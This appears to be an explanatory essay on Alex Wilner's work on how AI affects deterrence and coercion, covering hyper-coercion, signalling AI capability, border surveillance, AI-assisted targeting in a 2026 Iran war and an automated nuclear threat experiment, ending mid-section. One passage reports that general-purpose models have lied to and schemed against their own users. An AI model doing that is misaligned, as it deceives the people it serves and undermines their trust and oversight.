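# Alex Wilner on how artificial intelligence changes coercion and deterrence

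## What deterrence requires and how Wilner came to study AI

Alex Wilner is a Canadian political scientist at Carleton University in Ottawa who studies deterrence, the practice of persuading an adversary not to take an unwanted action. Since about 2018 he has written on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects threats, both between states and against terrorists, criminals and hackers. He has not set out a single thesis, but his view across several papers is that AI may strengthen the means of coercion while weakening the communication and judgement on which coercion depends. A state with good AI might see an attack coming earlier, decide faster and defend itself better. But it might be unable to show a rival what its software can do, and in a crisis the two sides' machines might react to each other faster than people can think. Wilner wrote most of these papers with co-authors, and nearly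 all the claims in them are tentative.

### Kinds of threat

Coercion means using threats to influence what an adversary chooses to do. Deterrence is coercion meant to keep an adversary from acting, as when a country stations tanks along a border so that its neighbour will not invade. When the threat is meant to make an adversary do something it would otherwise avoid, it is called compellence. A navy might, for example, blockade a port until the government releases its hostages.

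Strategists usually think compellence is harder than deterrence. In *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (Osinga and Sweijs, 2021), a collection of essays from the Netherlands Defence Academy, the cyber scholars Stefan Soesanto and Max Smeets say this is because a government that changes course under pressure often loses face. They think cyber operations could make compellence easier, because the victim can give in without the public learning of the attack.

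In writing on deterrence, the defender issues a threat and the challenger decides whether to act despite it. Denial means convincing the challenger that its action would fail or gain little, as a shop does when it chains its display laptops to the table. Punishment means threatening to harm the challenger afterwards. The standard military example is nuclear retaliation, where the first strike may well succeed but the attacker would lose its own cities in return.

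In delegitimization, which is less familiar, the defender attacks the beliefs, reputation or public standing on which an adversary relies. A government might help respected clerics dispute a militant group's religious case for killing civilians, in the hope that the group loses recruits and donors. Wilner had written on the idea by 2014. In their chapter of the Dutch volume, Wilner and Babb describe an AI version in which Russia quietly threatens an American candidate with faked video, which would ordinarily be called blackmail. Soesanto and Smeets use the term in a milder sense, for gradually building norms so that a cyberattack damages the attacker's reputation.

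### Five conditions, and the difference between deterring and defeating

In a NATO conference paper, Wilner names five conditions for deterrence. The first is some degree of rationality. The challenger can be angry or badly informed, but it has to weigh the harm an action could bring it against the benefits. The second is that both sides prefer to avoid violence, since a group that wants to fight for its own sake has no reason to heed a warning. The third is communication, in which Wilner includes reassurance. The challenger has to know what it must not do and what will happen if it does it. It also has to believe that the defender will leave it alone if it holds back, because otherwise it gains nothing by complying.

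The fourth condition is that the challenger must believe the defender is able and resolved to carry out the threat. Scholars call the strength of that belief the threat's credibility. Even a very good weapon doesn't deter a challenger that hasn't heard of it. Finally, the defender has to know who the adversary is, because otherwise it can't direct the threat at anyone or carry it out against the right party.

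Several of these conditions were already harder to meet in cyberspace before Wilner turned to AI. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, whose work Soesanto and Smeets survey, concluded in 2015 that cyber deterrence suffers from problems of rationality, attribution (working out who carried out an attack) and secrecy. They proposed that states rely on deception instead. AI affects the same conditions. When leaders rely on software for advice, it becomes less clear whose reasoning a threat is supposed to influence, and a defender whose strength is a computer program has trouble demonstrating that strength.

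Wilner also draws on Thomas Schelling, the American economist who wrote *Arms and Influence* (1966), to distinguish deterring an adversary from defeating it. Deterrence requires an adversary that could attack but decides not to. A perfect defence, such as a shield that stops every missile, defeats an enemy that fires at it but has not deterred that enemy from firing.

In practice, the line between defence and deterrence is less sharp. The same shield deters by denial as soon as the enemy hears of it and concludes that firing would waste missiles. Whether a defence has deterred anyone therefore depends on what the other side believed and decided, which outsiders can rarely observe. This matters for AI because much of what Wilner expects it to improve (detection, prediction, interception) is primarily a way of defeating people. An algorithm that picks out smugglers' boats may help the coastguard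 catch them, but it does not deter the smugglers if they put their losses down to bad luck and keep sailing.

### From terrorism and hacking to AI

Alex Wilner's Carleton University faculty profile lists a first degree in political science and biology from McGill, a doctorate from Dalhousie and a postdoctoral post at ETH Zurich. He worked at Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight laboratory, before joining Carleton's Norman Paterson School of International Affairs in 2015. He still also works on strategic foresight, a set of methods for thinking through possible futures, and has trained more than 1,400 Canadian public servants in it since 2017. This background is probably part of why his AI papers discuss possible developments more than measured effects.

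Wilner first studied terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, scholars and officials argued over whether anyone could deter terrorist groups at all, given that some of their members were willing to die. Wilner asked which parts of a terrorist organisation threats might still influence. He edited *Deterring Terrorism* (2012) with Andreas Wenger, then wrote *Deterring Rational Fanatics* (2015), using the title to reject the objection that fanatics cannot calculate. His second edited volume, *Deterrence by Denial*, came out in 2021.

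Scholars divide research on deterrence into waves. Jeffrey Knopf counts four, and Osinga and Sweijs take his count as a starting point. The first wave responded to the invention of the atom bomb. The second, in the late 1950s and 1960s, used deduction and game theory. The third, mostly from the 1970s on, tested those theories against cases and statistics, and the fourth studied rogue states and terrorists after the Cold War. A fifth may now be forming, and Wilner and his co-authors expect AI to be a prominent part of it.

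Carleton University credits Wilner with shaping both the fourth and fifth waves, though it is his employer and not a neutral judge. His books on terrorism clearly belong to the fourth. His research on cyberattack falls between the two and overlaps in time with his work on AI. He held a federal grant on cyber deterrence in 2016 and 2017, and won longer awards on the same subject starting in 2020 and 2021.

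The cyber debate he joined was large and unsettled. Soesanto and Smeets found that publications on cyber deterrence peaked at 480 in 2016 and then declined. They sort the scholars into three groups. The first thinks cyber deterrence works, or sometimes fails, much as ordinary deterrence does. The second thinks cyberspace has its own problems that better theory could solve, and the third would drop the idea or replace it with a different strategy. They think the theory is still stuck somewhere between the first and second waves because it lacks large datasets and thorough case studies. Research on AI and deterrence had even less to draw on when it started.

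Wilner moved into AI research with funding from Canada's Department of National Defence. Wilner and Babb list two grants from its Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security programme (IDEaS), for 2018/19 and 2020/21, and a third from a related programme, Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security, for 2019/20. The grants paid for a project called AI Deterrence, which aimed to give a systematic theoretical and empirical account of how AI affects coercion in physical space and online, drawing on criminology and on terrorism and intelligence studies as well as international relations.

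In *New Research Explores AI's Implications for Defence, National Security and Intelligence*, a Carleton University news story about the project, Wilner said that hardly anyone had explored the relationship between AI and deterrence. He expected AI to improve the "certainty and severity" of a coercive message, that is, to make a threatened response more likely to follow and more painful when it does, but he added, "We don't know yet." He said armed forces were already using AI, mostly for back-office work such as logistics, training and helping analysts sort data, and that identifying targets would probably come next.

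### The main texts

The NATO conference paper, most likely from 2019, is the earliest of the relevant texts on AI. Wilner and Babb cite a 2019 work by Wilner as one of only three recent exceptions to the general neglect of the subject. The NATO paper sets out the five conditions and the distinction between deterring and defeating, which make up most of the theory behind the later pieces.

Wilner next wrote a chapter with Casey Babb, then a doctoral student at Carleton, for the Osinga and Sweijs collection, the 2020 volume of the Netherlands Annual Review of Military Studies. The volume's copyright date is 2021, but RUSI, the London defence institute where Babb was an associate fellow, announced the chapter on 10 December 2020 in a notice titled *New Technologies and Deterrence* (2020). The chapter covers only military deterrence between states. It discusses the speed of decisions, weaker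 states' use of commercial AI, autonomous weapons, differences in ethics between rivals, and the credibility of military threats. Wilner and Babb also introduce the term "hyper-coercion" for using AI to predict an adversary's next move and prevent it.

Wilner, Babb and Davis (2021), in *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence*, cover a wider range of threats, from organised crime and terrorism to nuclear conflict. Jessica Davis is a former senior analyst at the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. The article appeared on 25 July 2021 in Lawfare, an American national security publication, and reports what the three learned from dozens of interviews and consultations during the defence-funded project. Most of the people they quote are current or former officials and researchers at policy institutes, so the article records informed opinion about AI and deterrence and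 does not measure how any adversary behaved.

Wilner wrote the most recent text, *Artificial Intelligence and National Defence: A Strategic Foresight Analysis*, with Ryan Atkinson. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it in 2025 as CIGI Paper No. 316.

### Speculation about narrow AI

Wilner and Babb call their chapter "structured speculation". They start from what machine learning could do at the time and ask what deterrence might look like once armed forces and intelligence services used it. They concede in a footnote that some scholars expect less of the technology. These scholars argue that opponents can easily fool it, that it handles even simple tasks badly when they cross domains, and that it often cannot explain how it reached a result. Wilner and Babb also admit that very little empirical work existed, and they recommend case studies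 as the next step.

Wilner limited the argument to narrow AI, systems that do one kind of task, such as recognising faces or finding missile launchers in satellite images. He described general AI, a system able to do any intellectual work a person can, as science fiction. General-purpose models have improved a lot since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. On 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

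METR's tasks are largely software work with answers that a program can check, which is a different sort of problem from reading a hostile government's intentions. Even so, the boundary Wilner drew between usable and fantastic AI is out of date, and other writers have discussed AI well beyond it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, discusses the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a great power on the way to superintelligent AI could give its rivals an opening for a disarming preventive strike. Lonergan treats this as an example of the hype around the subject. Wilner's arguments mostly don't require superintelligence, since a program that only found missile launchers could unsettle a nuclear rival if the rival believed it worked.

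## How AI could strengthen threats through speed, prediction and force

### From data to hyper-coercion

Armed forces collect far more data than their analysts can review. *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes them as "data rich and information poor" and cites this as the reason the Pentagon started Project Maven, its main programme for applying AI to surveillance data.

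Wilner and Babb describe several steps by which AI might turn data into influence over an adversary. Suppose a country monitors a hostile neighbour's army by collecting satellite photographs, radio traffic and records of train movements. Software compares these with earlier years and flags anything unusual, such as field hospitals moving towards the border outside the exercise season. Analysts learn of it in minutes instead of days, and commanders get a list of possible responses while there is still time to use them. The software also uses the neighbour's past incursions to estimate where its troops will cross this time. The defender reinforces that stretch of border first, and the neighbour calls the operation off. If this happens often enough, the neighbour may stop planning incursions.

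This is what Wilner and Babb mean by hyper-coercion. They compare the final step to general deterrence, in which a standing threat keeps a challenger from preparing an attack, whereas immediate deterrence stops a particular attack that is already expected. By Wilner's distinction between deterring and defeating, only this final step is deterrence, and it depends partly on whether the neighbour knows about the software.

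Dave Palmer, who used to work for the British intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5, similarly told Wilner and colleagues that AI was unlikely to deter criminals on the spot at European borders. He expected it to help border agencies notice unlawful behaviour and pass the information on to others, who could use it in a wider effort.

Wilner and Babb expect AI prediction only in the long term and offer little evidence for it. They cite one technical paper, about a system for forecasting geopolitical events, and two news articles. In the near term, they expect software to give commanders more options sooner. They also expect commanders to hand some tasks, including targeting, over to software when time is short.

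Hyper-coercion is supposed to change what an enemy decides, which distinguishes it from hyperwar, a term that Wilner and Babb take from Darrell West and John Allen of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. In a hyperwar, software sifts data almost as it arrives and leaders decide correspondingly fast. A state could win one without changing anyone's mind, by destroying the enemy's forces before they move. Allen and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, write that the word dates from the Second World War, when it referred to fighting in many theatres at once, and that the speed gained by automating decisions is new.

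Speed matters for deterrence because a threat has to arrive while the challenger can still back down. Wilner and Babb also expect some benefit from using AI in logistics. A threat to launch a large overseas operation is more persuasive if the adversary thinks the sender can organise the transport, fuel and spare parts it needs.

A challenger that learns its habits make it predictable has a reason to change them. Wilner warns that it may turn to brash and novel actions, which a program trained on its past behaviour would be least able to foresee. The defender's success at prediction would then have made its opponent more dangerous. Wilner and Babb add that when both sides use predictive systems, each prediction may go out of date quickly because the other side's software has already reacted to it. A state that expects its advantage to be brief may be tempted to strike before it ends.

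### Denial and punishment

AI could strengthen denial by making attacks less likely to succeed. In missile defence, the defender has minutes at most to detect an incoming missile, identify it and aim at it, so faster and more accurate software should reduce the number of hits. In cyberspace, Wilner and Babb emphasise persistence more. A program can watch a network day and night, and an intruder who keeps failing to get in may stop trying.

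Maschmeyer (2025), in *Deception and Detection*, argues that defenders have more to gain than attackers from automation in cyberspace. Attackers need creative deception, which he thinks AI models are bad at, whereas defenders mostly need to recognise patterns, which models do very well. Models may not stay bad at deception, however. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) notes that general-purpose models have lied to their own users and schemed against them. Fooling a user is a different task from evading a network's defenders, but these cases make it harder to assume that models can't deceive.

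Software that finds targets quickly can support threats of punishment by directing retaliation at those targets before they move. Machines can also carry out missions that are too dangerous or too long for human crews. Lonergan agrees that speed and scale could make threats of punishment more credible, since the damage would be greater and harder for the victim to prevent. But she adds that if a punishment comes so fast that nobody can halt it, the adversary has less reason to believe that complying will keep it safe.

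This example uses invented numbers, not Wilner's, to show how denial and punishment combine. A challenger thinks an attack has a 0.6 chance of a gain of 100 and a 0.25 chance of a punishment that means a loss of 80. Its expected result is 0.6 × 100 − 0.25 × 80 = +40, so it attacks if doing nothing is worth zero. Suppose AI then halves the chance of success, doubles the chance of punishment, or does both.

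| What AI improves for the defender | Chance of success | Chance of punishment | Expected result for the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.25 | +40 |
| Denial | 0.3 | 0.25 | +10 |
| Punishment | 0.6 | 0.5 | +20 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.5 | −10 |

In this case, the challenger expects to lose by attacking only with both improvements in place. But a government that expects to lose 20 by doing nothing, perhaps because it is losing its hold on power, would still prefer an attack in which it expects to lose 10. The probabilities are also the challenger's own estimates, which may be wrong.

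### Swarms and the balance between attack and defence

Wilner leaves open whether AI will help defence or attack more. He and Babb describe the improvements in defence above, but they also report Kenneth Payne's argument that AI should on the whole favour offence, because of its speed and precision and the knowledge it can gather. Wilner and Babb think this might lead states to rely more on punishment than on denial, as they did in the Cold War. They cite *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) by Payne, who is at King's College London, but call him Keith Payne. Keith B. Payne is an American nuclear strategist, whom Cimbala and Lowther quote on misjudging opponents in their *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*.

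Even if AI favours offence, it won't necessarily strengthen deterrence by punishment, because it makes the challenger's first attack more likely to succeed as well as making the defender's retaliation more effective. In the example above, if the chance of success rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while the chance of punishment doubles to 0.5, the challenger's expected result is 80 − 40 = +40, the same as before.

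Wilner and Babb's main example of a new offensive weapon is the swarm, thousands of small, cheap, disposable drones that coordinate their movements. A single drone could not defeat a fighter jet or a destroyer, but a few thousand together might overwhelm one, a tactic military writers call saturation. They cite Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, who thinks swarms could undermine expensive older weapons. Wilner and Babb say that defenders could use swarms too, but they expect the tactic to favour offence and punishment.

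Iran tried saturation on a large scale in its 2026 war with the United States and Israel. Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War*, reports that Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first week. A Shahed-136 drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 to make, while a Patriot air defence interceptor costs about $3.7 million, and crews normally fire two at each target. Countries in the region used over 800 Patriot missiles in the first days. Even so, Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed at least 228 military structures or pieces of equipment, including a $300 million radar in Jordan that served another missile defence system.

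This supports Wilner and Babb on saturation but provides little evidence about AI. Feldstein attributes Iran's results to the drones' low price and large numbers, and their improving accuracy to probable Russian help with targeting. The drones were not the self-coordinating swarms that Wilner and Babb had in mind. The balance may shift again, because Ukraine has developed much cheaper weapons for shooting drones down. Feldstein thinks President Zelensky promoted these weapons when he visited the Gulf in March.

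### Weaker states and faked video

Earlier military technologies that changed deterrence, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, came largely from governments. Companies do most of the work on AI, so Wilner and Babb expect it to spread faster. A small state or an armed group might buy AI tools that it could never develop itself and use them to resist or threaten a stronger opponent. Wilner and Babb admit that weaker actors may lack the data to train them.

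Their most extreme example, which they call fanciful, is a weak state that deploys autonomous airborne or underwater "doomsday" drones armed with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons so that it can retaliate after a first strike. More plausibly, a weak state could use commercial AI to improve its cyberattacks and propaganda.

Strong states can buy commercial AI too. In the Iran war, the United States made a commercial language model central to its targeting, while Iran relied mostly on cheap hardware. Feldstein cites estimates that Iran had 2,500 to 4,000 ballistic missiles and thousands of drones, perhaps as many as 80,000. These weapons made the war much more expensive for the United States and Israel but did not deter them from fighting it.

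Wilner and Babb's AI version of delegitimization is the threat to release a deepfake, a realistic synthetic video or recording of a real person. They expect it to be hard to counter, because victims can't easily prove that a video is false or find out who made it. A blackmailer's anonymity is limited, however, because it has to tell the victim what it wants, and the victim can publish the demand. The victim can also call the video a fake, and voters who have seen many fakes may well believe the victim.

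In his later *Deterrence by De-legitimization in the Information Environment* (2024), Wilner instead treats delegitimization as a defence against people who spread disinformation. The methods he recommends mostly involve telling the truth, and he doesn't mention deepfakes. Governments can agree on norms with their allies, publicise an autocrat's hidden wealth, or make their own citizens harder to fool. He cites the Dutch trial over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, and scholars argue that the evidence from that trial discredited Russian accounts of the disaster.

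Wilner also concedes that the concept of delegitimization is "still rather fuzzy", since other scholars count it as a form of denial or punishment. The deepfake threat looks like ordinary punishment, because a candidate who gives in is avoiding harm to their reputation, and nobody has changed their beliefs about what is legitimate.

### Can AI lift the fog of war?

Hyper-coercion depends on the defender knowing fairly well what the adversary is doing. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, doubts that AI can provide that knowledge in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book about AI and nuclear war. American officers have promised near-total awareness for decades. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface.

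Lin (2025) reviews the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* and describes two of Geist's reasons for thinking such promises will keep failing. One is that data can be wrong, because sensors break and enemies plant false reports. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which data to ignore, but can't get that theory from the data, because any data used to build it might also be wrong.

Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much calculation a problem requires. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. More sensors would rule out some of these arrangements, but they would also give a computer more readings to fit together. Geist argues that this work grows faster than the available computing power, so the answer may come too late to be useful, after the missile launcher has driven away.

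Lin, who admires the book, points out that this result applies to the hardest cases. Commanders may seldom face those, and they can often use an approximate answer, which takes much less calculation. But an approximation relies on assumptions about the problem and may be far off if they are wrong.

An enemy can exploit those assumptions. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, imagine "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception by combining decoys, fake radio traffic and careful placement of real equipment. They think the side that hides has an advantage because it has complete data on its own forces, while the side that searches has only fragments. They expect that states will no longer be able to tell whether attack or defence has the advantage, and they don't conclude that AI favours either. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of Geist's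 book, describes his related idea of "engineered multistability", which means arranging for every sensor reading to have several plausible explanations.

Wilner and colleagues report that the European Union used AI to intercept more people-smugglers on the Mediterranean routes to Italy and Spain. The authorities then realised that smugglers were sending out misleading mobile phone data to confuse the system. Wilner and colleagues think this can count as a success for denial, because the deception takes effort and makes some of the smugglers' activities less feasible, but also as a failure, because the smugglers become more sophisticated.

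Geist's argument weakens Wilner and Babb's suggestion that AI may remove the fog of war more than it weakens hyper-coercion itself, because a defender can deter without seeing everything. In the numerical example, cutting the attacker's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3 and making punishment more likely was enough to deter, and an imperfect system might do both. Geist is mainly concerned with finding physical objects such as launchers and submarines, but hyper-coercion also requires predicting what an adversary will do next. That may be even harder, because the adversary's leaders may not have decided.

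### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The 2026 war gives some evidence about the early steps of Wilner and Babb's sequence. Foreign Policy reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and put together strike plans. According to Feldstein, they hit over 1,000 of these targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir oversees and which then used Anthropic's language model Claude. The system produced coordinates, recommended weapons and drafted legal justifications, and officers gave final approval. According to a book on Maven that Feldstein quotes, the American military's capacity was under 100 targets a day before the system, 1,000 with it and 5,000 once it included language models.

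AI shortens the path from data to action, roughly as Wilner and Babb predicted, but the targets may not have been chosen as well as they were quickly. The *New York Times* verified damage to at least 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities, and an American strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 children. Feldstein blames part of the harm on the Pentagon's removal of checks that had slowed targeting. Such errors also weaken the reassurance that deterrence requires.

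Faster targeting in a war doesn't show that anyone was deterred. Iran lost most of its senior leaders and suffered damage that Feldstein puts at 57 per cent of its GDP, yet it kept firing until the ceasefire, attacked energy plants in neighbouring countries and closed the Strait of Hormuz. It may have avoided some other action for fear of American strikes, but Feldstein reports no evidence of that.

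Wilner thinks that the Trump administration expected less resilience from Iran and that the Pentagon may have underestimated cheap drones. The American military could find a thousand targets in a day but still seems to have misjudged how Iran would respond. Nothing he reports suggests that anyone asked Maven to forecast Iran's strategy, so the war was not a test of prediction software.

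## Signalling AI capability and making threats credible

### A capability nobody can see

In the numerical example, a challenger that never hears about the defender's better AI attacks because it still expects to gain 40. The defender could tell the challenger about its AI, but Wilner and Babb think AI capability is unusually hard to announce convincingly. Software is harder to measure from outside than tanks, missiles or economic output, and much of its quality depends on data, which Wilner and colleagues say governments rarely advertise even to friendly countries. The defender could prove its capability by giving the rival a copy of the program, but it would then lose its advantage.

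The rival therefore has to guess how good the defender's AI is. If it guesses too low, it may start a fight that it would otherwise have avoided. An overestimate gives the defender some extra deterrence, although it might make a nuclear rival panic. Because outsiders can't check, a state with poor AI can make the same boasts as a state with good AI, so everyone has a reason to discount both states' claims.

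Joe Burton of the New Zealand Institute for Security and Crime Science told Wilner and colleagues that deterrence worked in the Cold War because "we knew what a nuclear explosion looked like". A nuclear test shows other countries that the bomb works without helping them survive it. But an adversary that knows what detection software looks for may be able to evade it. If a border agency reveals that it finds boats by their phone signals, smugglers can leave their phones on shore. Richard Pinch, a former adviser on mathematics research at GCHQ, called this "educating the adversary".

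Secrecy has a drawback too, since it can weaken deterrence. Darek Saunders of Frontex, the European Union's border agency, said that no government department publishes how it detects things. A smuggler who loses a boat can't tell whether AI, ordinary intelligence or bad luck was responsible, so he has no particular reason to fear the AI.

Anthony Finkelstein, then Britain's chief scientific adviser for national security, recommended letting adversaries know that a system exists while hiding how it works. Wilner and colleagues want more research on how to do this, and suggest looking for an AI equivalent of openly testing a nuclear or anti-satellite weapon. A defender might privately tell a rival where three of the rival's mobile missile launchers had been the night before. This would reveal the result but not the method. But the rival might suspect a spy, and would probably start moving its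 launchers differently anyway.

### An example from cryptography

Two AI companies disclosed a capability in roughly this way in December 2026, although they were not trying to deter anyone. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid, but declined to name the algorithms.

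On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had told the American government. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The companies wanted people to replace the affected cryptography before anyone could exploit it. They were not making a deterrent threat, because they named no adversary, no action they wanted to prevent and no punishment.

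Still, outsiders had some reason to believe the weaknesses were real without seeing the methods. A British agency vouched for them, and both companies moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. A hostile government might give the British confirmation less weight, because the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner.

Finkelstein's advice would not have protected this capability for long if a state had used it as a threat. The threat would have encouraged rivals to move to the newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, and they could have done so without learning what the weaknesses were. Whitehouse said that these standards already protect about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

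### The border study

Wilner's team studied European border security as a test case. Between January and March 2020, they interviewed experts at Frontex, GCHQ, RUSI, the Alan Turing Institute, the cybersecurity company Darktrace and several other organisations. The list doesn't include smugglers, although they would know best whether AI had changed their plans.

One system in the study was iBorderCtrl, which the EU tested in 2019 at selected crossings in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. A computer-generated figure on a screen questions travellers while software scans their faces for "micro-expressions", signs of stress too slight for people to notice, and makes an initial risk assessment. This roughly fits Finkelstein's advice, since travellers can see the figure but not how the software judges them. Wilner and Babb give no figures on how well it detected lies or whether it discouraged anyone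 from crossing.

They list five early findings from the border research:

- Deterrence with AI comes from a process, not directly from the technology.
- Defenders have to balance showing what they can do against protecting it.
- Adversaries may adapt or move their activities elsewhere, which undermines apparent successes.
- To measure success, researchers have to establish what the adversary would have done without the AI.
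- Ethics will strongly influence whether and how governments use AI for deterrence.

In their 2021 article, Wilner and colleagues group their findings under four headings. Measurement no longer has its own heading, but they mention part of the problem under communication. They write that it will be nearly impossible to tell what AI has contributed to deterrence unless governments say publicly how they use it to monitor behaviour.

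Criminologists use the term "displacement" when offenders move to another place or another type of crime. Wilner and colleagues give the example of an adversary that is deterred at sea by AI and turns to cyberattacks instead. Whether the defender is better off depends on how much harm the new activity does. A navy that keeps a rival's submarines away from its undersea cables has gained little if the rival hacks the companies that run the cables.

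Adversaries can also adapt to a capability that nobody has announced. If Saunders is right that agencies don't publish their methods, the smugglers who sent false phone data in the Mediterranean must have guessed that the authorities were tracking phones, or learned it from somebody. The authorities then lost much of the benefit of secrecy without gaining that of a public warning. Wilner and colleagues expect more sophisticated adversaries to develop more sophisticated countermeasures, so a hostile state would probably be harder to keep up with than smugglers.

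### Jaywalkers in Jinan

In one example of deterrence by AI, Wilner and Babb write that facial recognition reduced jaywalking in Jinan, a city in eastern China, by 90 per cent. Cameras there photograph people who cross on a red light, and the police identify them and show their pictures and some personal details on a roadside screen.

Their source is Han (2018), in *AI Photographs Chinese Jaywalkers; Shames Them on Public Screens*, who quotes a traffic police officer, Li Yong, as saying that jaywalking cases at one major intersection had fallen from 200 to 20 a day. The same quotation appears in China Daily's *Facial recognition installed at Chinese crossroads to tackle jaywalking* (2017), a Xinhua news agency story from 20 June 2017, when the equipment was about six weeks old. A day earlier, Global Voices' *Chinese Cities Are Shaming Jaywalkers With Facial Recognition Software* (2017) had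 reported Li's claim as a 90 per cent reduction in jaywalking. Wilner and Babb also omit that the figure is for one intersection, and so present it as a figure for the whole city.

Li worked for the police force that was using the cameras. Neither Han nor China Daily explains how the police had counted jaywalkers before, or compares the intersection with similar ones that had no cameras. Some pedestrians may have crossed further down the road instead, and six weeks is too short to tell whether the rest would start jaywalking again.

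Cheng, Dong and Pang (2025), in *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, made this kind of comparison for cameras aimed mainly at drivers. A large city in southern China installed machine-learning cameras at different intersections at different times, which let them compare accidents there with those at intersections that had older cameras or none. Accidents near the new cameras fell by 8.3 per cent on average. The effect lasted, and they found no sign that the cameras had pushed accidents elsewhere. They attribute part of the effect to drivers learning about the cameras and changing how they drove. This is much better evidence than the Jinan figure that AI surveillance can deter people, though it doesn't test that figure, which is about jaywalking rather than accidents.

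Neither case is much evidence about deterring states. The police in Jinan have authority over every pedestrian and can punish almost anyone they identify, with a fine of 20 yuan (about $3), a short traffic course or 20 minutes helping to direct traffic. They can also advertise the cameras freely. But a government thinking of invading its neighbour can deceive the neighbour's sensors, wait for a better moment or retaliate if somebody punishes it. Governments also make such decisions too rarely for anyone to count a fall from 200 to 20.

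Wilner and Babb suggest that publicly announced surveillance of cities and borders might discourage organised criminals, terrorists and foreign spies. These groups resemble jaywalkers more than states do, because a single government can watch and arrest them. But they have much more to gain than jaywalkers do from evading the cameras.

### Cheaper threats and resolve

A challenger that knows what the defender's machines can do may still doubt that the defender will use them. Wilner and Babb expect AI to reduce this doubt for missions that are too dangerous or too long for human crews. A government might hesitate to send pilots on a raid from which few would return, and a challenger could count on that hesitation. If it can send drones instead, the government's threat of a raid becomes more believable.

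Erik Gartzke, whose argument they report in a footnote, thinks automation could have the opposite effect, because a government that risks less also shows less resolve. Stationing 5,000 soldiers in an ally's border town shows that a government is prepared to lose some of them, whereas stationing 5,000 drones there shows only that it could afford them. The soldiers' deaths would also make it hard for the government to stay out of the war.

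Both arguments may be right, since they apply best to different threats. Drones make the threat of a single raid more believable because the raid is cheap, but they are little evidence that the defender would keep fighting if the war became expensive. An adversary that expects to survive the first raids will care more about how long the defender would keep fighting.

### Different rules for machines

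Governments also differ in what they will let machines do. When Wilner and Babb wrote their chapter, the United States and several European allies openly opposed letting AI kill people without human intervention. Wilner and Babb thought China, Russia and Israel might be more willing to delegate such decisions. They call this difference a moral asymmetry.

A state with fewer scruples might announce that its drones will choose their own targets in a war, hoping that a rival that has ruled out such weapons will give way. The rival might respond by keeping its rules vague, so that nobody can rely on its restraint. Wilner and Babb liken this vagueness to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state raises the risk of disaster without fully controlling whether it happens.

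Differences in how allies use AI could weaken a joint threat. An army that requires an officer to approve every target may slow down a partner that doesn't. Allies may also refuse to share data for training AI, or to use intelligence that AI has produced. An adversary that notices these disagreements may doubt that the alliance would act together.

Thorsten Wetzling of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, told Wilner and colleagues that European countries approach AI differently because of their history and strategic culture. Wilner and colleagues say that Germany's history of authoritarian rule makes Germans especially wary of what governments could do with AI, while an Israeli interviewee saw "little resistance" to using it for national security. These differences could plausibly cause friction, but nobody in the article describes a joint operation that failed because of it.

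Companies may impose their own limits. An interviewee at the Brookings Institution told Wilner in January 2019 that fewer than ten thousand people worldwide determine the next generation of AI, and wondered what would happen if they refused to help the military. Wilner and Babb think such refusals could favour China, where companies seem more eager to work with the government or have no choice.

### An experiment with automated nuclear threats

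In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether a state can make a threat more credible by automating it. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because the leader who carried it out would probably get their own country destroyed. A computer with orders to launch would do so anyway, unless somebody had programmed it to take that outcome into account. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automation to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. Wilner and Babb cite Horowitz's views on swarms.

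They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to attack its troops with missiles or strike aircraft. Everyone first read a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat by Vladimir Putin to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO carried out such an attack. In one version of the explicit threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other a computer would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected the NATO attack. Members of the public read one version, while Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

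After each version, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and said whether they would support crossing it. For the second public sample, Schwartz and Horowitz made the two explicit threats more alike by removing a sentence that said a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin.

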